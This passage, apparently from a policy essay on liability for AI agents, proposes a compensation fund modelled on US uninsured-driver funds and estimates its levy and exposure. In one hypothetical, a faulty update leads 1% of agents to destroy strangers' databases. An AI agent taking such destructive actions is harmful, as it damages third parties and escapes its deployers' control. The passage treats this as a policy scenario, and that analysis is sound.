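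Shavell mentions a narrower model that some American states have used, in which a fund pays people injured in car accidents when the driver at fault can't. In New Jersey, car insurers contributed to the fund. A similar fund for AI agents could pay when the extension author is anonymous or the deployer is a hobbyist with no assets. Victims could still sue everyone else, so the fund would weaken deterrence less than the vaccine programme's near-immunity does.

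Any such fund would need a limit for a single event or a government guarantee. A levy of $5,000 on each of 100,000 agents would raise $500 million a year. One faulty update that made 1% of them destroy a stranger's database would cost $1 billion.
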